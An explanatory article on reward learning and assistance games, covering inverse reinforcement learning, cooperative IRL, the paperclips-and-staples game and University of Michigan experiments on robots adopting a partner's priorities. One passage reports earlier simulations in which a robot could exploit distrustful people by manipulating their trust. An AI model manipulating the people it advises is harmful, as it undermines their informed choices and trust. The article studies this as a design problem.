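# How robots fail when they adopt a reward learned from a person

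## What it means for a robot to adopt a learned reward

Reward learning is a field of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how a machine can estimate what a person values from what the person does. Engineers use it because goals are hard to write down. For example, a household robot has to balance speed against care for the furniture, and few owners could specify that balance numerically in advance. A robot *adopts* a learned reward when it plans as if its estimate of the person's values were its own goal. If the estimate is wrong, the robot competently pursues the wrong goal. When the robot and person work on a task together, the robot's behaviour can also distort the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

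### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, and the robot chooses its actions to make the total as large as possible over time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate the idea with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. Three considerations matter there: staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the far side. Each has a reward weight, a number that sets how much it counts, and the reward of a route is the weighted sum:

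r(route, w) = w₁ · (stays off the rug) + w₂ · (keeps the rug clean) + w₃ · (reaches the far side)

The robot goes round the rug if the first weight is large and straight across if it is small. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng used the same weighted form and gave driving as a task where people find it difficult to write down how to trade off the considerations.

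Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell began by describing the set of all reward functions under which a given way of acting is optimal. That set is usually large. An owner who walks round the rug may dislike treading on it or may only mind the dirt. A reward function that gives every route zero also fits the walk, because it makes all routes equally good. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir concluded that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function, and they proposed using a probability distribution over reward functions instead.

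### A belief over reward weights

Such a distribution is the robot's belief. Before the robot has observed anything, the belief is the prior, P(w). After it has seen the owner take a route, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | route) = P(route | w) · P(w) / P(route)

The term P(route | w) needs a human model, that is, an assumption about how a person with weights w would act. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better routes are exponentially more likely:

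P(route | w) = exp(β · r(route, w)) / Σ exp(β · r(route′, w))

The sum runs over every route the person could have taken. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best route. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the distribution that assumes the least about someone who settles for a nearly optimal choice. For longer tasks, Ramachandran and Amir replace the reward of a route with the long-run value of each action and multiply the probabilities of all the actions observed. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Boltzmann model as standard.

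A small version of the room illustrates the update. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic here and in later examples with the room comes from no published source. The straight route takes four steps, two of them on the rug, and the way round takes six. Every step has a reward of −1. The robot considers two kinds of owner: a careful one, for whom each step on the rug carries a further −3, and an indifferent one, for whom the rug makes no difference. The careful owner values the straight route at −10 and the way round at −6; the indifferent owner values them at −4 and −6. With β at 1, the careful owner goes round 98% of the time and the indifferent owner 12% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and sees its owner go round once, it then assigns an 89% probability to the owner being careful. Much of this confidence comes from what the designer assumed about people in setting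 β. With β at 0.1, the same walk would have raised the probability only to 57%.

### Wanting coffee and serving coffee

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) begin with the simplest proposal, that the robot learns the human's reward function and then behaves according to it. They object that this would give the robot desires nobody wants it to have. For example, people's morning behavior often shows that they want coffee, and a robot can learn this through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. Stuart Russell, a co-author, makes the same point in an essay for Edge, where a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee is "not learning to desire coffee or tea".

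When a robot copies a person's reward function, the reward can end up referring to the robot instead of the person. If the owner's reward function gives a high number to "I have coffee", then in the robot's copy "I" means the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving the robot a fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, which it can pursue better as it learns the human's reward function. The high number then still applies to the owner having coffee. In many tasks this problem cannot arise, because the reward describes a shared result such as a clean rug, and a robot that copies the reward acts exactly like one that maximises it for the human. The search robot in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) replaces its own reward weights with those it has learned from its partner, and does so without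 this problem.

Redefining the robot's goal as reward for the person doesn't correct any errors in its estimate of that reward. Suppose the owner has made coffee all week only because the tea ran out. If the robot took this as a preference for coffee, it will keep bringing the owner coffee after the tea is back, even with the new goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell says that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want" and falls short of ground truth. What people do is also only evidence of what they want.

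### One estimate or the whole belief

A robot that serves the person can handle its uncertainty in two ways. It can pick a point estimate, a single reward function drawn from the belief, such as the mean or the most probable member, and plan as if that were the truth. Or it can plan over the whole belief, weighing each possible reward function by its probability and taking into account that later evidence will shift those probabilities. With ŵ for the point estimate and b for the belief, the two rules are:

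- acting on a point estimate: choose the plan that maximises r(plan, ŵ)
- planning over the belief: choose the plan that maximises the average of r(plan, w) over w drawn from b, where the plan may depend on what the robot learns along the way

Using a point estimate is sometimes reasonable. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward function also minimizes expected loss over the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this result to a robot that has finished learning and works without supervision, and conclude that it does best by acting on the mean. The result requires that no more evidence will arrive and that the designer cares about the average outcome. A designer who worries about the bad tail of the posterior needs more than the mean even when no more evidence will arrive, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes policies planned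 for such a risk-averse criterion. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives a reason for this caution: a machine that acts in a person's place, unlike one that only gives advice, cannot rely on the person to stop a bad decision.

The choice of point estimate also matters. When the belief has several separate peaks, Ramachandran and Amir regard the most probable reward function as less representative than the mean. But the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Choi and Kim's objection that the mean averages in many reward functions that disagree with the demonstration, so it can lead to behaviour that contradicts what the person did. This does not refute the theorem about the mean, since a policy can be the best on average and still fail to reproduce the person's behaviour.

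The two rules differ when the robot can still learn something. In the room with the rug, a robot that is 89% sure its owner is careful has a mean rug cost of about 2.7 per step, so it goes round, for a value of −6. If it could ask the owner first, it would go round for a careful owner and straight across for an indifferent one, for an average value of −5.78. The answer is therefore worth about a fifth of a step. At 57% confidence, it would be worth about four times as much. A robot that acts on the mean goes round at both confidence levels and assigns no value to asking, because it treats the rug cost as already known.

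Assistance games are two-player models in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows it. The robot therefore plans over its belief about that reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because larger ones require solving intractable decision problems under uncertainty.

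### Regret and misspecification

Regret measures what an error costs. It is the true reward lost by acting on the estimate instead of on the person's actual reward function:

regret = V(best plan for w, judged by w) − V(best plan for ŵ, judged by w)

Here w stands for the person's actual weights, and V is the total reward a plan earns. If the owner is indifferent to the rug, a robot that goes round earns −6 where −4 was possible, so its regret is 2. A wrong estimate can also cause no regret. If the true rug penalty is 3 and the estimate is 1.5, the robot still correctly goes round. But if moving the furniture lengthens the way round to nine steps, a robot with the same estimate crosses the rug and earns −10 where −9 was possible. Good behaviour in one room is thus weak evidence that the weights are right. In their simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured regret, the distance between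 estimated and true rewards, and difference in behaviour, and found relatively little correlation among the three.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues define a related quantity, assistance regret, for a person and a robot working together. It compares the reward the pair earned over repeated interactions with the reward that the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, so it reflects poor coordination as well as the robot's choices.

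Some errors shrink as the robot sees more of the person, but errors caused by misspecification may not. A model is misspecified when the true reward, or the true way the person acts, lies outside what the model allows. For example, the owner may have gone around the rug to water a plant by the window. The robot's model has no weight for plants, and Bayes' rule can only divide the probability between the careful owner and the indifferent one, so the robot's belief that the owner is careful still rises to 89%. Watching the owner water the plant every day would make the robot almost certain of this. The model can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a chair blocked the direct route, the owner never chose between two routes. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk because a robot usually has to guess what a person was choosing from.

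Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model IRL currently uses, so some misspecification of the human model is normal. Even a model that predicts behaviour accurately may be wrong about the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that machine learning is good at matching observed signals but offers much less assurance about the hidden quantities behind them, which include values. In simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps a person who is still finding out which of several options gives the highest reward. When the robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew and only made occasional slips, its help could leave the pair worse off than no help at all.

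### Learning inside a shared task

In classical IRL, the robot watches and the person acts. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert's policy does not change in response to earlier actions and observations, which lets them treat each observed action as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities. This assumption fails in a joint task. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe the robot in such a task as a player whose actions may affect the person's outcome, so the person may choose an action partly to influence the robot.

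Suppose the robot and its owner now carry a table across the room. The robot is 89% sure that the owner is careful about the rug, so it steers around the rug, and the owner follows, holding the other end. If the robot mistakes the effect of its own steering for another free choice by the owner to take the long route, its confidence rises to 98.5%, and to 99.8% after a second table. But an owner who didn't care about the rug would have followed too, so the two trips provide almost no information about the owner's preference, and a correct update would have left the robot's confidence near 89%.

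A robot can also cut off its evidence by finishing the job before the person has had a chance to choose. But influence over the person can help as well. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes self-driving cars that came to back up slightly at four-way stops, which signals to a human driver to go ahead and helps resolve the ambiguity. Whether influence helps depends on whether the robot's model accounts for it. The owner with the table might pull towards the rug, and Jeon and colleagues would have the robot treat that pull as evidence about the reward, not merely as a disturbance to its path. Whether one pull is enough depends on how certain the robot already is and whether its model contains any reason for the pull.

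To understand a failure of this kind, we need to know where the error enters, what makes it grow or persist once the robot begins to act on it, and what the person can still do about it. The error may enter through the prior, the human model, the list of considerations or the step from a belief to a single estimate. The person might respond by acting differently, correcting the robot or stopping it.

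## A two-move game about paperclips and staples

The smallest game in which a robot can act on a learned reward has two moves. The person acts first, and the robot watches and then acts on a larger scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set such a game in an office that needs paperclips and staples. The game can be solved by hand, so it gives exact numbers for the harm done by a mistaken estimate, the value of asking a question and the effect of a helpful demonstration.

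### The formal game

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a formalization of a class of assistance games. A CIRL game consists of:

- S, the states the world can be in
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
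- P₀, the probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, the players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and earn the same reward. The robot can base its choices only on the states and actions so far, so it cannot work out θ from the rewards. θ plays the same role as the weights w in the room with the rug.

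The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The person teaches and the robot learns when doing so raises the reward they share, though the definition requires neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play its part in a best pair while remembering only the current state and its belief about θ.

### One move each

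In the office game the person goes first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. With p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

R = θ · p + (1 − θ) · q

where θ lies between 0 and 1. A person with θ at 0 cares only about staples, and one with θ at 1 only about paperclips. One paperclip and one staple together are always worth exactly 1. The robot starts with a uniform belief, in which every θ is equally likely.

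What the robot learns from the first move depends on how the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first suppose a person who makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is higher. If this person makes two staples, the robot's belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The robot's best move then follows from Theorem 2 of their paper, the result about acting on the mean once learning is over. With m for the mean, its options are worth:

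- 90 staples: 90 · (1 − m)
- 50 of each: 50
- 90 paperclips: 90 · m

The robot should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. When m is 1/6, it makes 90 staples, for an average reward of 75.

The theorem relies on the reward being linear in θ, so that averaging the parameter gives the same result as averaging the reward. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose θ is the hour at which the person wants a delivery, with even odds of 9 a.m. or 5 p.m., and only a delivery at the right hour earns any reward. The mean hour is 1 p.m., when a delivery is certain to earn nothing. A robot that averaged the two reward functions instead would deliver at 9 a.m. or 5 p.m. and be right half the time.

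### What a question is worth

If the person makes one of each, the robot's belief about θ is uniform between 1/3 and 2/3, with a mean of 1/2, and the robot makes 50 of each for a reward of 50. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not from a published source, but they follow directly from the rules of the game. If the robot could learn θ exactly before its move, it would switch to staples for θ below 4/9 and to paperclips for θ above 5/9. Each of these cases has a probability of one third and an average reward of 55. The overall average would be 53.3, so a question that reveals θ is worth asking if it reduces the reward by less than 3.3 units. The loss from not asking can be larger for a particular person. If θ is 0.35, 90 staples would have earned 58.5, so the robot's regret is 8.5.

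A robot that keeps only a point estimate, the mean, can't work out this value. If the robot instead thought the person was equally likely to want only paperclips or only staples, the mean would still be 1/2 and the robot would still make 50 of each. But an answer would now raise its reward from 50 to 90, a gain of 40 rather than 3.3.

The spread of the robot's belief isn't enough to determine whether a question is worth asking, either. After two staples the belief covers a third of the range, just as it does after one of each, yet a question is worth nothing because staples are the best choice for every θ below 1/3. Not asking is sensible if the belief is correct but dangerous otherwise. If the person made two staples because the paperclip wire had run out, and their θ is really 0.9, the robot makes 90 staples and earns 9, where 90 paperclips would have earned 81. By the robot's own calculation,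 even a free question would have gained it nothing. Theorem 2 doesn't prevent this, because it takes the belief as given.

### Demonstrating and teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubt that a person teaches a robot well by acting as an expert would with no robot present, which is what classical IRL assumes the person does. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long, both of which a teacher would spend time on.

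Their Theorem 3 is that in some games, the person's best reply to a robot that assumes an expert is to stop acting like one. The office game proves this, and Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the steps. An expert who considers only their own two items makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this responds to two staples by making 90 more, to one of each by making 50 of each, and to two paperclips by making 90 more. So the person is choosing between totals of 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips.

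A person with θ = 0.49 values two staples at 1.02 and one of each item at 1, so an expert with this θ makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Making one of each gives the higher total for everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

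Averaged over all values of θ, the gain from teaching is small. In an unpublished calculation, the expert and the robot earn 69.0 together, while the teacher and the robot earn 69.27. The same expert and a robot that knew θ from the start would earn 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all the reward lost because the robot doesn't know θ. The person's three possible moves reveal θ only roughly, but that is enough for the robot to know which of its own three moves to make.

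A designer who builds in the expert assumption should therefore expect experienced users to violate it. In the office game, a robot that wrongly makes this assumption still chooses well, but it becomes far too certain. After seeing the person make one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 1/2 and that it has nothing left to ask. If the person was following the rule of thirds from the earlier example, θ could be as low as 1/3, and making 50 of each would then give a regret of 10 units.

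### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching matters more in a larger problem by simulating a robot on a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map while it learned. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward depended on closeness to 3 or 10 known points, each with a weight between −1 and 1 that only the person knew. The robot estimated these weights with maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the noisily rational model to whole paths, and then planned with its estimates.

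One simulated person, the expert, simply collected as much reward as possible. In an example with two attractive areas, it went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else. The other simulated person was a teacher and chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up how close the path comes to each point along the way, and φ(θ) is the average total the robot expects from someone with weights θ. The first term is the path's reward, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot, scaled by η. In the example, the teacher visited both areas, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the true reward.

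The experiment compared the two on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights for each number of features. The teacher did better on every measure. The dissertation gives the averages, and lower is better:

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Distance from the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teacher | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teacher | 4.3 | 13.3 |

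With 3 features, teaching nearly eliminated both the regret and the error in the estimate. With 10, it cut regret by almost three quarters but brought the estimated rewards only 13% closer to the true ones. The robot behaved much better on this map but was still wrong about much of the reward. The teacher's formula also used the robot's own method of inference, an advantage few people have.

In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the teacher to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path. In the room with the rug, for example, perfectly rational owners with rug penalties of 3 and 30 would walk the same way. A robot that expects some noise also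 expects the owner with the penalty of 3 to cross the rug more often, so a teacher can use the path to show which penalty applies.

Teaching also depends on the two players understanding each other. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation proves that a person and a robot can each make the best reply to the other and still miss the best joint solution. In his example, a simulated robot has to learn whether its user likes or dislikes lava from a demonstration on a map where lava makes no difference and several routes are equally good. If the person picks among those routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and neither player can improve the result alone. If they share a convention in which one route means "go to the lava" and another means "avoid it", the robot always makes the right choice, and the demonstration is just as good. But a robot that reads actions as deliberate signals can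 also go wrong, as a later case with a block-building robot shows.

### When learning and acting are separate

In the office game, the robot does all its learning before it acts. Many real tasks don't separate learning from acting so neatly, and *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, examines what a robot loses if its design separates them anyway. Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that in what he calls reward learning, one module works out what the person wants and a second module acts on that conclusion. In assistance, a single module does both. The separation can still hurt a robot that keeps track of its uncertainty, since the first module may pass on a whole probability distribution and the two modules would still be separate.

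Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. The two-module design can't produce this plan because the second module can't choose to ask a question. The plan also requires the robot to foresee, while it is still making the crust, that it will later learn which filling she wants.

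Separating the two modules also affects which questions the robot asks. A module that only estimates the reward might ask what time its owner likes to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house and where they would hide if aliens landed. All three answers would reveal the owner's preferences, but to recognise that the last question can wait, the robot has to know what it is likely to be doing, and that knowledge is in the other module. In the office game, a module designed only to narrow down θ would have as much reason to ask about two staples as about one of each, though only the second answer could change what the robot makes.

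The third loss is the chance to learn from what the person does during the task itself. Shah describes a robot that is loading the dishwasher when it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. A robot that learns first and acts later would have to watch a whole pie being made and help with the next one. Helping early is an advantage only if the robot reads the person correctly. Someone gathering flour and butter may be making biscuits, and a robot that acts on a wrong guess can get in the way.

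People often suggested to Shah that a robot could alternate between the two modules, learning for a few steps and then acting for a few. He and his colleagues concluded that this does not solve the problem, because the modules still don't communicate. In the pie example, an acting module that has no information about an upcoming question has no reason to stop at the crust, so it might as well guess a filling and bake the pie. Shah and his colleagues showed that assistance and reward learning are equivalent when all the communication comes before all the action, so separating the modules does no harm in that special case.

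These advantages assume an ideal robot. Shah said that the paper is about whether people would want the optimal behaviour in an assistance game, not how to compute it. Computing it is hard because the robot has to update a probability for every reward function the person might have and plan for everything it might learn. The original method for solving CIRL games also had to consider every rule the person might use to turn preferences into actions. With 3 actions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules.

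*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search. Because the person knows θ, the planner can work out their best action directly from what the robot intends to do next. This makes finding exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. The method also works when the person isn't perfectly rational, as long as the robot's model correctly describes how their choices depend on the long-run value of each action. In the larger games that could now be solved, the best solutions still had the person taking worse actions on purpose as signals to the robot. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since developed the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that two players repeat many times. A later case, a building assistant in Minecraft, tests an approximate method on a much larger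 task.

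## A search team whose robot takes on its partner's priorities

In a series of experiments at the University of Michigan, a person and a robot searched a simulated town together. The robot could revise its estimate of the person's priorities after every building, whereas the robot in the office game watches one move and then acts. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) compared a robot that adopts this estimate as its own goal with two robots that keep their own goals. Adopting the estimate helped in one of the paper's two experiments but not in the other.

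### Forty buildings and a choice at each

The participant plays a soldier who has to search 40 sites for gunmen. Before each search, a drone scans the building and reports the probability of a threat inside. The robot, which is software, then recommends either sending in an armoured vehicle first or going straight in, and the participant decides. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy and gives full protection. A soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. The robot also has some advance information about the threats that the participant lacks, so the participant has a reason to listen to it.

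In the second experiment, described more fully in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), participants had 25 minutes, and 23 of the 40 sites contained a threat. Sending the vehicle to every site would have taken 10 of those minutes.

The person and the robot each have a reward function of the same form:

R = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost)

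The health weight w lies between 0 and 1. Bhat and colleagues ran simulations of the same task in which meeting a gunman unprotected reduces health by 10 units and deploying the vehicle takes 10 units of time. The weighted loss is 10 · (1 − w) for sending the vehicle and, on average, 10 · w · p for going straight in, where p is the probability of a threat. The vehicle is therefore worth sending when p is above (1 − w)/w. A person with a health weight of 0.8 would send it whenever the threat was above 25%, and one with a weight of 0.5 would never gain by sending it. This threshold and the worked figures that use it below do not come from a published source.

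In an assistance game, the person's reward function defines success. Bhat and colleagues do not assume a true reward function of this kind. The person and the robot have different priorities, and the experiments test what happens when the robot gives up its own.

### A human model that includes trust

A person may accept a recommendation because they agree with it or because they trust the robot. The robot's human model allows for both. It treats trust, t, as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The average trust is α/(α + β). After site i, the parameters change as follows:

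- αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ · vˢ
- βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + (1 − pᵢ) · vᶠ

Here pᵢ is 1 if the recommended action gave the person at least as much reward as the other action would have, and 0 if it gave less. The numbers vˢ and vᶠ set how much a success or a failure changes this person's trust. In an invented example, a person has α at 4 and β at 2, so their average trust is 0.67. If vˢ is 1 and vᶠ is 2, a success raises it to 0.71 and a failure lowers it to 0.5.

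This way of updating trust comes from *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. In that paper, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that it accurately tracked their participants' trust from moment to moment. They also sorted participants into three types: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. These differences matter because the robot needs an estimate of a person's trust to interpret what that person does.

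With probability t, the person simply follows the recommendation. Otherwise they choose for themselves according to the noisily rational model, and they may still end up choosing what the robot recommended. If q(w) is the probability that a person with health weight w would pick the recommended action unaided, then:

- P(accept) = t + (1 − t) · q(w)
- P(reject) = (1 − t) · (1 − q(w))

The robot uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief b(w) about the person's health weight:

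- after an acceptance, the new b(w) is proportional to [t + (1 − t) · q(w)] · b(w)
- after a rejection, the new b(w) is proportional to (1 − t) · (1 − q(w)) · b(w)

It then takes the mean of the belief as a point estimate.

### Three ways to use the estimate

Bhat and colleagues gave the robot three strategies:

- The **non-learner** assumes that the person has the same weights as the robot. It uses these fixed weights for everything, including its predictions of the person's trust and choices.
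- The **non-adaptive learner** learns the person's weights and uses them to judge whether its advice succeeded, to estimate trust and to predict what the person will do. It still chooses its recommendations by its own fixed weights.
- The **adaptive learner** learns the person's weights and also chooses its recommendations by them. It is the robot that adopts a learned reward.

The non-learner and the non-adaptive learner pursue the same goal but can give different advice. Both plan around how likely the person is to follow a recommendation and how it will affect later trust. In their earlier study with 12 students, Bhat and colleagues expected the advice to differ because the non-adaptive learner predicts these reactions better.

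The same study gives a reason to match the person's weights that is unrelated to being liked. In earlier simulations by Guo, Shi and Yang, simulated people who distrusted the robot did the opposite of what it recommended. The robot could exploit this by manipulating their trust unless its designers explicitly rewarded it for gaining trust. Bhat and colleagues report that their human model removes this problem as long as the robot and the person have the same values. A robot with different priorities may still benefit from managing the person's trust.

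### Results with and without an informed prior

Thirty students took part in the first experiment and 24 in the second. Each student completed three missions, one with each strategy, in an order that varied between participants. Before each mission, they set a slider to show how much they cared about health relative to time. After each site, they used another slider to report how much they trusted the robot's recommendations.

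The experiments differed in the learning robots' prior. For the first, Bhat and colleagues ran the learning algorithm on data from earlier participants and averaged the results. This informed prior leaned towards saving health. In the second experiment, the prior was uniform. The averages were:

| Measure | Prior | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Informed | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
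| | Uniform | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted (of 40) | Informed | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Uniform | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | Informed | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| | Uniform | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | Informed | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| | Uniform | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, students trusted the adaptive learner more than either of the other robots, accepted more of its recommendations and were more willing to rely on it. These differences were all statistically significant. The students also reported less frustration with it and felt they had performed better. The non-adaptive learner did barely better than the non-learner, so learning the person's priorities made almost no difference unless the robot acted on them.

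Actual performance did not improve significantly. Bhat and colleagues measured it as the average of the percentages of health and time remaining, weighted by the priorities the student stated before the mission. A student who set the health weight to 0.7 and finished with 80% of their health and 30% of their time would score 65. The University of Michigan announced in a March 2024 press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, that both trust and team performance improve when the robot adapts. The evidence supports this for trust and for how well the students thought they had done, but not for measured performance.

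Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance stayed level because the screen gave students enough information to decide for themselves. The students made similar choices with all three robots, and only the adaptive learner came to recommend what they were going to do anyway. If the researchers are right, this agreement made the work feel easier and raised trust but changed little about the mission.

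With the informed prior, the three robots were nearly indistinguishable. The adaptive learner performed worse, but not significantly (p = 0.136). Students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34), and this was the only significant difference. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner harder to predict. They didn't test this explanation, and the difference may also be due to chance. The experiment compared the strategies on seven main measures, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide because the measures were not independent.

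### Which weights the robot kept

Bhat and colleagues conclude that adapting to the individual helps only when no informed prior is available. But the non-learner never updates a belief, so a better prior for learning can't help it, and average trust in it still differed between the experiments, at 0.73 in the first and 0.42 in the second. That gap of 0.31 is larger than the adaptive learner's 0.23 advantage over the non-learner in the second experiment. By my rough calculation from the paper's averages and standard deviations, the gap is about six standard errors, so chance differences between two groups of students from the same university are unlikely to explain it. Average trust in the adaptive learner differed far less, at 0.72 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second.

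The likely explanation is that the fixed weights changed too. The paper on the two experiments describes these weights only as fixed, but in the study with 12 students, which used the same strategies and a uniform prior, Bhat and colleagues say that the uniform distribution, whose mean is 0.5, also set the weights of the robots that did not adapt. For a future study, they propose setting these weights from data instead, which is very close to the design of the experiment with the informed prior. The robots with fixed weights therefore probably leaned towards health in that experiment and valued health and time equally in the other.

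A weight of 0.5 is not neutral in this task. With the costs from the simulations, a robot with this weight never recommends the vehicle based on immediate reward. For a student who put health first, this advice would have turned out badly at all 23 sites with a threat. The costs in the experiment may have differed from the simulated ones, but the robot would still have taken more risks than most of its partners wanted.

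The second experiment therefore shows that a robot with poorly chosen weights does better if it can replace them. It provides less evidence on whether learning from each person beats a good default. A direct test would give the same participants both a robot with fixed weights taken from earlier data and a robot that starts with a uniform prior and adapts. The closest available comparison is between the two experiments. Trust at the end of the mission averaged 0.81 for the non-learner with the informed prior's weights and 0.64 for the adaptive learner that started with a uniform prior. The participants were different, so this is only suggestive.

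A good default is also easier to find when people largely agree. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were fairly homogeneous and that most people can be expected to favour health in this task. If half the participants had strongly preferred speed, an average weight would have suited few of them, and learning from each person would probably have helped more.

### Good advice that loses trust

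In their simulations, Bhat and colleagues varied the health weights of both the person and the robot. When 70% of sites had threats, trust fell sharply if a cautious person worked with a bold robot, or vice versa. Such a mismatch reduced trust much less when only 30% of sites had threats.

They also compared an adaptive robot with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. Simulated people with weights below 0.5 trusted both robots about equally, because they preferred to go straight in, which the fixed robot recommended. People with weights above 0.5 trusted the fixed robot less as threats became more common, while the adaptive robot learned their preference and kept their trust.

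However, matching weights did not always preserve trust. Trust was generally low when both the simulated person and the robot were extremely averse to risk. The robot chose its advice by the expected reward, while the person judged that advice by the actual outcome.

Suppose the robot and the person both have a health weight of 0.95, and 30% of sites contain a threat. Sending the vehicle carries a penalty of 0.5 units, and going straight in carries an average penalty of 2.85. The robot should recommend the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5%. Since the drone usually reports a chance of about 10% even for an empty building, the robot recommends the vehicle almost everywhere. But at the 70% of sites that are empty, the person sees that going straight in would have carried no penalty, so the advice counts as a failure. If successes and failures affect trust equally, trust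 drifts towards 0.3, even though the robot has the person's exact priorities and follows them well.

Bhat and colleagues use this result to argue that a robot should not always match the person's values completely. They say that full alignment with an extremely cautious person may reduce both performance and trust, whereas ignoring the person's values will certainly reduce trust when the risk is high. They suggest a compromise between the two. They also point out that a person's priorities may not be the best for the team's task.

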